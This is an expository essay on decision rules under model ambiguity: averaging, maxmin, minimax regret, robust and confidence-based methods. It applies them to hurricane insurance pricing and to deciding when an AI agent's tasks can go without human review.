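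The Dominica case covers 3,000 low-income homes, and its models differ on damage instead of storms. One hazard model feeds six damage models, which make different assumptions about how well the houses are built. The premiums run from $469,580 to about $1.4 million. With equal weight on the highest and lowest capital estimates, the premium is $934,322, which is roughly five times the expected annual loss and higher than the premiums from five of the six models. Putting all the weight on the highest estimate raises the premium by another 43%. Both blends again gave premiums below the equal-weight one, and the frequency blend gave the lower of the two.

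The researchers then gave 40% of the weight to the most pessimistic damage model, in which the houses have no storm protection, and divided the rest among the other five. The severity blend rose above the equal-weight premium, but the frequency blend did not. When the remaining weight was divided evenly, the severity blend exceeded the equal-weight premium only if the pessimistic model had more than 28% of the total weight, and the frequency blend only if that model had more than 69%.

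The premiums show that an insurer that blends models treats ambiguity as if it did not matter. In both cases, it would have held much less capital than the amount estimated with its most pessimistic model. The Grantham Research Institute's summary goes further and concludes that blending can make an insurer price risks as if it were seeking ambiguity. The premiums give weaker support for this because the benchmark uses only the two most extreme capital estimates, so one very pessimistic model can raise it a lot, as the Florida outlier did. When the models are this lopsided, a premium below the benchmark need not mean that the insurer likes ambiguity, and the researchers accept that the interpretation strictly holds only for a symmetrical set of models. The cases are also simplified, with a single contract and no other business.

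### How far an average can fall below the worst case

For a single failure rate, simple algebra limits how much an average can understate the danger. Every term in the sum *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … is zero or more, so the total cannot be smaller than any one term:

*p̄* ≥ *w*ₖ × *p*ₖ for every model *k*, and therefore *p*ₖ ≤ *p̄* / *w*ₖ

With equal weights on two models, a company that plans for the worst case uses a failure rate at most twice the average. For the example agent on one-minute tasks, the worse rate is 1.48% and the average is 0.98%, a ratio of 1.5. The permitted task length can differ by more. If the averaged rate is within the 1% limit, the Weibull rate is at most 2%, which caps tasks at 1.66 minutes, or 3.2 times what the Weibull model alone would allow. The actual limits are 31 seconds using the Weibull model alone and just over a minute using the averaged rate, about a factor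 of two apart.

The bound can also settle a decision without further calculation. The clinics with a limit of one failure in 2,000 messages need an averaged rate of 0.05% or less. Under the ceiling model, at least 0.5% of tasks fail, however short they are. If the clinics give that model a weight of more than 10%, the average exceeds the limit for every message, so averaging rules out unreviewed work, just as a worst-case rule would.

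The protection weakens as the weights get smaller. In the Florida case each model had a weight of one-fifteenth, so the bound guarantees only that the frequency-blended one-in-200-year loss is at least as large as the most pessimistic model's one-in-13-year loss. This is a weak guarantee for an insurer that has to survive much rarer losses.

The hard cases are therefore models that have a low weight but predict very frequent failures. On 20-second tasks, the log-logistic and Weibull failure rates average 0.48%. Suppose the company adds a model, with a weight of 1%, in which the agent mishandles a new file format and fails on 30% of these tasks. The averaged rate rises to 0.78%, and the company still skips the reviews. It expects to gain $1.11 a task, but if the unlikely model is right, it will lose $145 a task. With a weight of 2%, the averaged rate would be 1.07% and the company would keep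 the reviews, but nobody could defend choosing 1% over 2%.

A failure rate of 30% is easy to detect, since an agent that bad has less than a 3% chance of getting through ten tasks without a failure. The company should run that test before it argues about the weight. Averaging helps least with dangers that no present test can reveal, such as a file format that customers have not started using yet, because the company then cannot improve its guess about the weight.

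### The case for averaging

If the company considers the two models equally likely, its probability that a one-minute task will fail is 0.98%. By its own estimates, acting on any other number would cost it money over many such decisions. This consistency between beliefs and decisions is the main theoretical attraction of averaging. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues on similar grounds that anyone who must represent earthquake risk by one number should always use the mean, partly because safety goals and cost-benefit analysis already rely on averages. The company's 1% break-even limit is a cost-benefit calculation of this kind.

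Averaging also adjusts to new evidence automatically. Suppose the company starts with equal weights, then reviews 300 more one-minute tasks and finds one failure. That result is six to seven times as probable under the log-logistic model as under the Weibull, so the Weibull weight drops from 50% to about 13%. A worst-case rule has no weights to update, so every model in the set still counts fully until someone decides to remove it.

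Averaging also keeps one badly built model from stopping all unreviewed work, as it could under a worst-case rule. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state body that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses, uses a weighted average that limits the influence of extreme models. According to Paragon Strategic Solutions' *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026), the fund ranks six approved models by the annual losses they project for it and gives them weights of 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The weights depend only on rank, so nobody has to argue about which vendor's model is best. The drawback is that a model that differs from the rest gets a low weight even if it is the only one that is right.

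A fixed formula also makes it harder to choose the most convenient model. Mao reports that the rating agency S&P wanted insurers to use at least two of the three main vendors' models, partly to discourage "model shopping". A.M. Best, another rating agency, starts from a straight average and expects managers to be able to explain the figures they use. A company with an AI agent could adopt the same rule and fix the weights before testing.

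Earthquake engineers have had the longest argument about alternatives to the mean. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describes their standard method, the logic tree. Each branch is a choice of model or parameter value with a weight from a panel of experts, and the analyst multiplies the weights along each path and averages over the results. Nearly everyone reports the mean, though some use the 85th or 90th percentile. With two equally weighted models, either percentile is the worse model's result. Finland's nuclear regulator instead designs for the median, according to the research centre VTT. A bad tail may not affect the median at all. For example, if a model with a 10% weight gives a failure rate 100 times higher than the others, the mean rises about elevenfold while the median stays the same.

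### What an average leaves out

Publishing the spread beside the average does not fully make up for what the average hides. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* points out that a decision-maker who maximises expected value has no use for the spread. Two models that both give 0.98% lead to the same decision as two that give 0.49% and 1.48%. Whether that is a defect depends on how well the company could absorb the worse outcome. A firm that could absorb it easily may be happy to treat the two cases alike.

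Precise weights are harder to justify. Zanetti describes expert panels that often give only verbal judgements of the models, which the organisers must then turn into numbers. If the experts cannot put a precise probability on an earthquake, it is unclear why they should be able to put one on a model of earthquakes. The same applies to anyone deciding whether the Weibull model should get a weight of 45% or 55%.

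Scoring the models still requires judgement, because the weights depend on the scoring rule. *Effects of interviewers on response to income and wealth items* (2026), a paper on survey statistics, gives weights based on the BIC and on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which uses a penalty of 2 for each parameter instead of ln *n*. Suppose an analyst compares the log-logistic model with a version of the ceiling model that estimates the ceiling's height from the data. The extra parameter raises ln *L* by 2, and there are 230 tasks. With equal priors, the more flexible model gets a weight of 33% under the BIC and 73% under the AIC. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, which notes that Australia's weather bureau lists more than 50 scoring rules and related techniques for checking forecasts, advises relying on an average only when the uncertainty is small, there are enough data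 to score the models, and different scoring rules give similar results. The example agent's 50% horizon probably meets those conditions, but its failure rate on one-minute tasks does not.

The most serious objection to averaging for AI agents is that every copy of the agent shares the same error. Suppose the company lets the agent do a million one-minute tasks without review. If the log-logistic model is right, about 4,900 of them will fail and the company will gain about $2.6 million. If the Weibull is right, about 14,800 will fail and the company will lose about $2.4 million. Neither model predicts the average of about 9,800 failures, and running more tasks increases both the possible gain and the possible loss. Over a million independent tasks, luck would usually change the number of failures by no more than about 200 in either direction, while the two models' predictions differ by nearly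 10,000.

Blending the models does not help with an error in the failure model. The averages people are used to become safer with volume because good and bad luck cancel out, but a model error has nothing to cancel against. Mao lists a "false sense of security" among the dangers of blending. Calder and colleagues add that blending works best when the models rest on different data and assumptions, whereas the example agent's models all rest on one set of test results.

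To see the shared error in a simulation, the company should pick one failure model at random for each simulated year and use it for all million tasks. Over many simulated years, half will have failure losses of about $2.4 million and half about $7.4 million. If the company instead picks a new model for every task, nearly every simulated year will have losses close to $4.9 million. A company that can afford $6 million of failures would then pass its solvency test, even though by its own weights it has an even chance of losing more than that.

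## Worst-case and robust decision rules

Averaging lets a gain under one failure model offset a loss under another, although at most one of the models can be right. Decision theorists have devised other rules that keep the models' results separate. On the example agent's one-minute tasks, skipping the reviews gains the company $2.56 a task if the log-logistic model is right and loses it $2.41 if the Weibull is. Keeping the reviews gains and loses nothing under either model. With equal weights on the two models, skipping the reviews gains an average of 8 cents a task, so a company that averages would skip them.

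Some theorists object to putting weights on the models at all. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, describe a 70-year-old man who looks up his ten-year risk of heart disease on several medical websites and gets answers from 25% to 53%. Under the standard theory, if his choices obey certain consistency axioms, he must act as if he had a single probability, but the axioms don't determine which one. Gilboa and Marinacci doubt that it is rational to base important decisions on an arbitrary belief, and think he might do better to admit that he doesn't know the probability.

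Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, make a similar criticism of climate researchers, who often average their models because they think policy-makers need a single projection. Manski and colleagues argue that policy-makers can use the whole set of projections to reach a single decision. They also discount the finding that averages have matched the past climate better than individual models. The squared error of an average forecast can never exceed the average squared error of the forecasts in it, however poor they are, so the better match may follow from the algebra and not be evidence of skill.

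### Maxmin

Let *V*(*a*, *m*) be the expected value of option *a* if model *m* is right. The maxmin rule is to choose the option with the highest value of:

min over *m* of *V*(*a*, *m*)

Unreviewed work scores −$2.41 and reviewed work scores zero, so the company keeps the reviews. The rule uses the worst model, which is much milder than using the worst outcome. The company assumes that the agent fails on 1.48% of tasks, as the Weibull model predicts, not that the next task will fail.

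The statistician Abraham Wald recommended this approach in 1950 for problems with unknown prior probabilities. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (a 1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler showed which principles of choice lead to it. They started from Ellsberg's urns. If someone can't rule out any mixture in the second urn, it might contain no red balls or no black balls, so the lowest expected value of a $100 bet on either colour is zero. The same bet on the first urn has an expected value of $50, so a person who uses maxmin prefers that urn whichever colour wins, as most people do.

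To get this result, Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom of the standard theory. Under that axiom, someone who prefers *f* to *g* must also prefer a mixture of *f* and any third option to the same mixture of *g* and that option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if the third option is equally good whichever distribution is right. They also assume that mixing two equally attractive options never makes a person worse off, since one may do well where the other does badly. For instance, half a bet on each colour in the second urn pays $50 for certain. They proved that anyone who accepts these principles and some standard ones chooses as if by maxmin over some set of distributions.

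Gilboa and Marinacci describe critics' complaint that the rule is extremely cautious and seems "almost paranoid", as if nature would choose the probabilities to harm the person deciding. They reply that the set of distributions need not include every one the person considers possible, because it reflects the person's attitude as well as their information. A bolder person can therefore use a smaller set.

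This answers the charge of paranoia, but it makes the decision depend on which models the company includes. If someone adds a model, however far-fetched, in which the agent fails on 30% of short tasks, unreviewed work scores −$145. Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that a person can ignore a very bad scenario without breaking the axioms of a related worst-case rule, but only if every payoff in that scenario is lower than every payoff elsewhere. That exception doesn't help here, because keeping the reviews is worth the same under every model. In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, Bradley (2024) says that insurers who include every plausible model may set premiums and capital reserves that are not commercially viable. Bradley also finds that theorists have paid surprisingly little attention to how large the set of models should be.

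Maxmin can also make good test results useless. Suppose the company runs the 730-task test and stops reviewing only if it finds fewer than seven failures. If the Weibull model is right, this plan loses an average of 22 cents on each later task, because the test sometimes finds fewer than seven failures despite that model's higher failure rate. If the log-logistic model is right, the plan gains about $2.38. Under maxmin the company still prefers to review every task forever, because its worst case is then zero rather than a 22-cent loss. It can avoid this only by dropping the Weibull model from the set.

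The alpha-maxmin rule from the hurricane premiums is softer, because it also considers the best case:

*α* × (lowest *V*) + (1 − *α*) × (highest *V*)

With an *α* of 1 the rule is the same as maxmin, and with an *α* of 0 it depends only on the most favourable model. The company skips the reviews if *α* is about 0.52 or less. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested weighing the best and worst cases this way, and in 2004 Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci derived a version of the rule from axioms.

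In this rule, *α* describes an attitude to ambiguity, whereas a weight in an average describes a belief about which model is right. When there are only two models and one option is free of ambiguity, the arithmetic is the same, so a manager with an *α* of 0.5 makes the same choice as one who considers the models equally likely. Theory gives little help in choosing *α*. Gilboa and Marinacci report that the rule has been surprisingly hard to derive from principles. Later work found that if the number of possible states is finite, the 2004 axioms allow *α* to be only 0 or 1.

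### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different rule in 1951. Regret is the amount by which an option falls short of the best available option under the same model:

*R*(*a*, *m*) = (highest *V*(*b*, *m*) among all options *b*) − *V*(*a*, *m*)

The decision-maker chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if log-logistic is right | Regret if Weibull is right | Largest regret |
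|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the reviews | $0 | $2.41 | $2.41 |
| Keep the reviews | $2.56 | $0 | $2.56 |

Under minimax regret, the company skips the reviews. With two options and two models, this rule always agrees with an equally weighted average, because both compare the possible gain with the possible loss. The two rules can differ when there are more options. If the company can choose to review only some of the tasks, it minimises its largest regret by leaving about 52% unreviewed, which limits the regret to about $1.24 a task under either model. With an equally weighted average, it would leave them all unreviewed for an average gain of 8 cents a task.

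Manski and colleagues recommend minimax regret for climate policy. For each of six climate models, they find the path of emission cuts with the lowest total cost, including the cuts and the damage from warming. The regret of any other path is its extra cost if that model is right. A government that plans for the most pessimistic model may spend far too much if the climate turns out to be less sensitive. Manski and colleagues consider minimax regret less conservative than maxmin because it takes account of this waste, which maxmin ignores.

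But under minimax regret, an option that the company rejects can change which of the other options it chooses. Suppose the agent's supplier offers a warranty that costs $6.25 a task and pays the company $650 for each failure of unreviewed work.

| Option | Value if log-logistic is right | Value if Weibull is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the reviews, no warranty | +$2.56 | −$2.41 | $3.38 |
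| Keep the reviews | $0 | $0 | $2.56 |
| Skip the reviews, with warranty | −$0.52 | +$0.97 | $3.08 |

The company turns down the warranty, but now it keeps the reviews. Unreviewed work is no riskier than before, and its regret under the Weibull model has grown only because a better alternative was available. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses reversals of this kind to identify when someone perceives ambiguity.

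The rule satisfies the independence axiom, which maxmin does not, so each gives up one attractive principle. A company can reduce the problem by listing its options before it sees any results and leaving out those it would never seriously consider, but it would still have to decide whether the warranty belongs on the list.

### When new information upsets the plan

If the warranty offer expires after a month, the first table applies again and the company stops reviewing, although it has learned nothing new about the agent. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) consider whether forgone opportunities should still count when calculating regret. If they do, the company in this example keeps to its earlier decision. Halpern and Leung also work out when, in general, counting these opportunities guarantees a form of consistency over time.

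People who use maxmin can also change their minds because new information changes the worst case for each option. Imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone chooses between two bets with the same prize, one that wins if the ball drawn is red or yellow and one that wins if it is black or yellow. The chance of red or yellow could be as low as one in three, while the chance of black or yellow is exactly two in three, so under maxmin the person chooses black or yellow. Then they learn that the ball is not yellow. The chance of red is now at least one in three, but the chance of black could be zero, so they want to switch. They could have predicted that this news would make them want to switch, whatever the proportion of black balls.

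A company could similarly abandon a testing plan halfway through, after results it had anticipated. Theorists have found sets of distributions for which maxmin stays consistent if information arrives in a fixed order. A simpler remedy is to commit to the whole plan in advance. Bayesian averaging with fixed weights has the advantage of not having this problem.

### Smooth and penalised rules

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the weights but allow for a dislike of disagreement between the models. Their rule ranks options by:

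Σ *μ*(*m*) × *φ*(*V*(*a*, *m*))

Here *μ*(*m*) is the weight on model *m*, which represents the decision-maker's belief in that model, and *φ* is a curve that rises with value and represents their attitude to ambiguity. If *φ* is a straight line, the rule reduces to ordinary averaging. If the curve flattens as it rises, a loss under one model counts for more than an equal gain under another.

A common choice is *φ*(*x*) = −e^(−*λx*) / *λ*, where a higher *λ* means more aversion to ambiguity. The rule approaches averaging as *λ* approaches zero, and maxmin as *λ* grows. With equal weights and values in dollars per task, unreviewed work is equivalent to a certain gain of 5 cents when *λ* is 0.01 and a certain loss of 23 cents when *λ* is 0.1. The company starts to prefer keeping the reviews at a *λ* between 0.02 and 0.03, so even slight aversion cancels the advantage of 8 cents.

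The company should apply the curve to its total results, because an error in the model affects every task at once. Managers who would ignore a loss of $2.41 on one task may care a great deal about losing $2.4 million on a million tasks. The rule's main weakness is that it still needs weights, so it doesn't help a company that cannot justify any.

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, separate two kinds of doubt. A company that can't choose between the log-logistic and Weibull models is unsure what weights to give them. A company that suspects every formula on its list is wrong is worried about misspecification. The rule Hansen and Sargent developed for the second worry starts from one reference model, *Q*, and considers every other distribution, *P*, at a price:

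min over *P* of [expected value under *P* + *θ* × *R*(*P*‖*Q*)]

*R*(*P*‖*Q*) is the relative entropy, which measures how quickly one could tell from data that *P* is right and *Q* is wrong. Distributions far from the reference model have little influence when *θ* is high, but lowering *θ* gives them more influence and makes the decision more cautious. With the log-logistic model as the reference, the company skips the reviews if *θ* is above about $380 and keeps them if it is below.

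Few managers could say whether $380 is a sensible figure. A related method, distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the price with a limit. It finds the worst expected value among all distributions within a fixed distance of the reference model. If the distance is relative entropy, the limit can be expressed as an amount of evidence. When the true failure rate is 1%, results from 1,000 tasks typically favour that rate over the log-logistic model's 0.49% by about 8 to 1. A company that wants protection against any rate harder to detect than that breaks even in the worst case, and with a wider limit it has to keep the reviews. The Weibull rate is much further from the log-logistic rate, at over 700 to 1, so the company can reject unreviewed work even with a limit that excludes the Weibull model.

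### Asking for an acceptable result under every model

Another approach is to choose a robust action, which Bradley describes as one whose expected benefit exceeds a required level under every distribution under consideration. If the company requires unreviewed work to at least break even, it keeps the reviews, as it would under maxmin. It can skip them if it can afford to lose $3 million on a million tasks, because the net loss under the Weibull model is about $2.4 million. The company can therefore base the required level on how large a loss it can survive, which neither an average nor a regret takes into account.

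Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate instead. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, its central question is how far the data and models can be wrong while the result remains adequate. The robustness of an option is the largest distance *h* for which:

*V*(*a*, *m*) ≥ the required value, for every *m* within *h* of the best estimate

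The agent's failure rate on one-minute tasks could be roughly double the log-logistic estimate before unreviewed work lost money. The Weibull estimate is about three times the log-logistic one, so unreviewed work would lose money if the Weibull model is correct.

The answer can depend on how the analyst measures distance. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2011) quotes a passage in which the philosopher Jan Sprenger raised this weakness. Suppose the company also has more sensitive tasks, with an estimated failure rate of 0.2% and a limit of 0.5%. That rate could rise 2.5-fold before reaching the limit, so these tasks are more robust than the one-minute tasks when distance is measured as a ratio. They are less robust when it is measured in percentage points, because their margin is 0.3 points, compared with about 0.5 for the one-minute tasks.

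Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has a more basic objection. Info-gap is a version of Wald's maximin that looks for the worst case only around one estimate, so it is unsuitable when that estimate may be badly wrong. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* identifies it with an older tool, the radius of stability, which measures how far conditions can move before a system fails. The example supports the objection. Unreviewed work has no robustness if the analyst starts from the Weibull estimate, because it already loses money there. Info-gap is still useful as a sensitivity check if the company reports it beside the rival estimates. A statement such as "safe up to a doubling, but one model implies a tripling" would help a manager.

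In robust decision making, developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, analysts simulate a plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions instead of starting from a single one. They look for the conditions under which the plan does badly and change it to cope with them. In the example, they would vary the failure model, the cost of a failure and the number of failures that reviewers miss. They might then replace the plan to skip the reviews with the plan to run the 730-task test first. On later tasks, testing first has an average regret of at most 22 cents, compared with $2.41 for skipping the reviews immediately. The method is better for improving the options than for making the final choice, because someone still has to decide which remaining weaknesses are acceptable.

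### How the cost of failure changes the answer

Suppose an uncaught failure costs $1,000 instead of $500. Skipping the reviews gains only about 13 cents a task under the log-logistic model and loses about $9.80 under the Weibull. With the two models weighted equally, skipping loses about $4.80 a task on average. The largest regret is about $9.80 for skipping the reviews and 13 cents for keeping them. The company therefore keeps the reviews under averaging, maxmin and minimax regret. Under alpha-maxmin, it could skip them only if *α* were about 0.01 or less.

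| Cost of an uncaught failure | Equally weighted average | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $337 | Skip the reviews | Skip the reviews | Skip the reviews |
| $337 to $508 | Skip the reviews | Keep the reviews | Skip the reviews |
| Above $508 | Keep the reviews | Keep the reviews | Keep the reviews |

The three rules disagree only in the middle row, and the example's $500 is close to the top of that row's range. If the company has underestimated the cost of a failure by just 2%, it should keep the reviews whichever rule it uses. Checking that cost may therefore be more useful than debating which rule to use.

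### When the tail dominates the average

These calculations assume that every failure does the same amount of harm. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued in a 2009 paper on climate change that when losses can be enormous, the rarest outcomes can account for most of the average loss. Limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide can give the distribution of possible outcomes a fat tail, in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as it gets worse. If harm grows fast enough to outpace the falling probability, expected harm has no upper limit. In Weitzman's model, society would then give up almost anything today to reduce the risk.

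A small change to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose the lowest cost of a failure is $500, and each doubling of a cost halves the probability that a failure will exceed it. Under the log-logistic model, the company's expected loss is $2.44 a task, plus about $1.69 for each doubling of the largest possible loss above $500. The expected loss exceeds the $5 saving once a failure can cost more than about $1,400. If a failure can cost up to $10 million, the expected loss is about $27 a task, and with no maximum it is infinite. With a thinner tail, in which each doubling cuts the probability to a quarter, the expected loss never exceeds $4.88, so unreviewed work still saves money on average.

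William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the modelling of climate policy, replied that Weitzman's result holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the harm to people grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. If the harm has a limit, the expected harm is finite. Taken literally, Weitzman's argument would also justify unlimited spending to prevent asteroid impacts and other remote catastrophes, which no society accepts.

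Nordhaus is right that the infinity depends on these assumptions, but a finite limit on losses is not enough for an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. Weitzman accepted that some limit must exist and argued that the answer then depends heavily on where that limit is. In the fat-tailed version of the example, each tenfold increase in the largest possible loss adds about $5.60 to the expected cost of a task, which is more than a review costs. Tests of short tasks will not reveal the largest possible loss, but the company can cap it, for example by limiting how much money the agent can spend or how many records it can change at once.

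### Which rules suit a developer and which a regulator

A developer that bears its own losses has good reason to count the gains it would give up by being too cautious. Minimax regret counts them without requiring weights, and an average also counts them if the developer can defend the weights. Either rule should be combined with a limit on the total loss under any one model. Maxmin is harder to justify for losses the developer can easily absorb. If the log-logistic model is right, maxmin costs the developer $2.56 on every one-minute task.

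A regulator responsible for third parties has a different problem from the developer's, because the developer keeps the $5 saving while some of the losses may fall on customers and bystanders. These people lose under both models, with no offsetting gain, and their loss is about three times as large under the Weibull as under the log-logistic. A regulator can protect them by requiring that the expected harm to third parties stay below a fixed level under every credible model. Applying maxmin to total costs and benefits would suit a regulator less well, because a regulator is also responsible for the useful work it prevents. Minimax regret is a reasonable way to choose among the options that meet the limit on harm, especially if the costs and benefits fall on the same public, as they largely do in climate policy.

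Whose losses the regulator counts can matter more than which rule it uses. If it adds the $4,500 in customer losses from the break-even example to the company's $500, an unreviewed one-minute task loses about $19 on average even under the log-logistic model. Every rule then leads to keeping the reviews.

A developer that can't meet a limit under the worst model may be able to pass some of the risk to someone else. Bradley gives an example with three possible loss curves. An insurer that guards against all three needs about $10 million of capital to keep its chance of ruin below 0.2%, while a less cautious reinsurer that relies on only one needs about $8 million. The reinsurer can cover the extreme losses more cheaply, so both firms can gain from the deal. If the losses fall on third parties, a regulator should check that the reinsurer has good evidence for the curve it uses, since its capital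 may be too small if one of the other curves is right.

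## Deciding how wide a set of models to guard against

On one-minute tasks, a company that follows maxmin keeps the reviews if its set of models includes the Weibull, and skips them if the set contains only the log-logistic and ceiling models. The other rules for ambiguity also require someone to choose a set first. Bradley points out that theorists rarely even say whether the size of that set should reflect how uncertain the science is or how much the decision-maker dislikes uncertainty.

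Bradley treats the choice as a compromise between specificity and robustness. A flood planner can do a lot with the claim that the chance of a flood is 25%, but may not trust it. The claim that the chance is between 20% and 30% is safer because it holds under more models, but it may not help the planner choose between two designs. The planner could narrow the set by dropping models that fall below some standard of reliability or differ too much from the best one. Bradley warns that such cut-offs can be ad hoc.

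### The confidence approach

*Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) proposes choosing the set according to how much is at stake. The more important a decision is, the more confidence a person should have in a probability before relying on it. Confidence here means how sure someone is of the probability itself. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2019) compares two urns of black and white balls. After a million draws from the first, half of them black, a person can be very sure that the chance of black is one half. Nobody has drawn from the second, so although one half may still be the best guess, it would be reasonable to bet less on it.

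The approach has five steps:

1. List ranges for the probability, working outwards from the best estimate so that each range contains the one before. With rival models, the wider ranges take in more of them.
2. Sort the ranges into confidence levels, such as low, medium and high, according to the evidence for each. Keep only the narrowest range at each level.
3. Rate the stakes, for example by the worst possible outcome.
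4. Use a cautiousness function to find how much confidence those stakes require. A bold person requires less than a cautious one.
5. Apply a rule for ambiguity, such as maxmin, to the range for that level.

With maxmin, the value of option *a* is:

min over *m* in *D*(*σ*) of *V*(*a*, *m*)

Here *σ* is the stakes, and *D*(*σ*) is the set of models the cautiousness function selects. Ordinary maxmin uses the same set for every decision.

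Hill illustrates the difference with an urn of a million balls. A governor knows that at least 990,000 are blue, and advisers estimate that no more than ten are red. One bet wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red. If the governor relies on the advisers, the bet is worth about $9,990 on average in the worst case. A second bet is a thousand times larger. With so much at stake, the governor relies only on what is certain, which allows a 1% chance of red. In that worst case, the bet loses $100,000 on average. Under ordinary maxmin, nobody could accept the small bet and refuse the large one, because multiplying every payoff by a thousand does not change the decision. Hill assumes that each dollar matters equally, so a dislike of large losses does not explain why the governor treats the two bets differently.

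The approach also partly answers the objection that, under maxmin, one far-fetched model can stop all unreviewed work. If the company is considering a model in which the agent fails on 30% of short tasks, it can put that model in the outermost set, where it affects only the highest-stakes decisions.

Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, develops an alternative to maxmin as the last step, in which a person has no settled preference if their confidence is too low for the stakes. A company in that position could keep its existing reviews or refer the decision to someone more senior.

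Critics object that people who follow non-Bayesian rules can make inconsistent choices over time, as the example of the urn with red, black and yellow balls showed for maxmin. Hill accepts that this debate also concerns the confidence approach, but thinks the standard theory's trouble with severe uncertainty is a greater weakness.

### Pricing one hurricane contract

*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* applies the approach to an invented insurance contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. The insurer has no other business and must hold the full $100,000 in reserve. Holding this capital costs 5% a year, or $5,000, so the lowest profitable premium is $5,000 plus the expected payout.

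Ten models put the probability of a strike between 0.0061 and 0.0092. Their average, weighted by how well each model predicted past hurricanes, is 0.0072. The expected payout is then $720, and the premium is $5,720. Underwriters who distrust the average sometimes double it, which raises the premium to $6,440.

To find the confidence price, the insurer starts with the best-scoring model, which gives 0.0070, and adds the others in order of score. It plans to treat ranges covering up to four models as low confidence, five to seven as medium, and eight to ten as high. But the eighth model was designed for another region, and the modellers doubt it, so the insurer moves the eight-model range to the medium level. At that level, it will use only the five-model range, which is narrower.

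A strike could ruin the insurer but would not endanger anyone else's business, so the insurer rates the stakes at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its cautiousness function requires medium confidence for stakes between 0.6 and 0.9. The narrowest range held with medium confidence runs from 0.0068 to 0.0076, and maxmin uses the upper end, which gives a premium of $5,760.

| Method | Probability used | Lowest premium |
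|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.0070 | $5,700 |
| Weighted average | 0.0072 | $5,720 |
| Medium confidence | 0.0076 | $5,760 |
| High confidence | 0.0091 | $5,910 |
| Doubled average | 0.0144 | $6,440 |

The low- and high-confidence premiums follow from the same figures. At low confidence, the approach is slightly less cautious than averaging. A seemingly technical change in the grouping can change the price. Moving the eight-model range also raised the high-confidence premium by $50, because the high level then started with nine models.

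The doubled average, $6,440, is more than one and a half times the highest estimate from the ten models, so none of the models supports it. This does not prove that it is too high, because all ten models could share an error.

The gap between averaging and medium confidence is small partly because the example fixes the reserve at $100,000. For an insurer with many contracts, the choice of models also affects how much capital it needs. Bradley's rule for setting that capital combines an acceptable probability of ruin with a level of confidence that the true probability is no higher. The insurer holds enough capital to keep the probability of ruin acceptable under every model in the set for that confidence level. An autonomy threshold likewise needs a tolerable failure rate and a required level of confidence.

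### When nobody can rank the models

The insurer in the example had a trusted score for each model. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* also covers harder cases:

- If several scoring rules disagree about the best model, start with a range that covers every rule's first choice.
- If there is a best model but no reliable order for the rest, add them by how close their estimates are to the best model's. Closeness says nothing about quality, so the wider sets may add little confidence.
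- If there is no best model, start from the average and use a statistical method to build ranges around it. One such method gives every model an equal vote and fits a bell curve to the estimates.
- If none of these is defensible, use the widest envelope, which is the full range of the models' estimates.

Even the widest envelope may warrant only low confidence, because the models may all leave out the same process. If they do, a high-stakes decision requires a wider range of probabilities than any of them supports, in the extreme from 0 to 1.

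For the example agent, the three remaining models predicted about equally well in METR's comparison of curves, so the comparison cannot be used to rank them. On one-minute tasks, the bell-curve method puts the middle half of the distribution of failure rates between 0.71% and 1.26%. The average, 0.98%, is just under the 1% limit, but the upper end of that range is above it. A bell curve is also hard to defend with only three models, all fitted to the same test results. The remaining option is the widest envelope, which limits unreviewed tasks to 31 seconds unless a direct count of failures supports a longer limit.

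### Applying the approach to the example agent

A company that wants to use all three confidence levels might start with the log-logistic model, since METR uses it, and then add the ceiling and Weibull models.

| Confidence level | Models in the set | Longest unreviewed task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Log-logistic | 2.4 minutes |
| Medium | Log-logistic and ceiling | About 1 minute |
| High | All three | 31 seconds |

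The company also needs a measure of the stakes, such as the most it could lose before anyone noticed that the agent had begun to fail on every task. Suppose the company requires low confidence when that loss is below $50,000, medium confidence up to $1 million, and high confidence above that. If noticing takes a day, an agent that does 20 tasks a day puts $10,000 at stake and can do tasks of up to 2.4 minutes. At 200 tasks a day, the stakes are $100,000 and the limit is about a minute. At a million tasks a year, the stakes are about $1.4 million and the limit is 31 seconds. A monitor that stopped the agent within an hour would cut those stakes to about $57,000 and raise the limit back to about a minute.

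The test results do not justify the order in the table, so the company has to defend it with arguments about how agents fail. If the company put the Weibull model first, the limit would be 31 seconds at every level. If it put the Weibull second, the limit would be 31 seconds at medium confidence as well as high.

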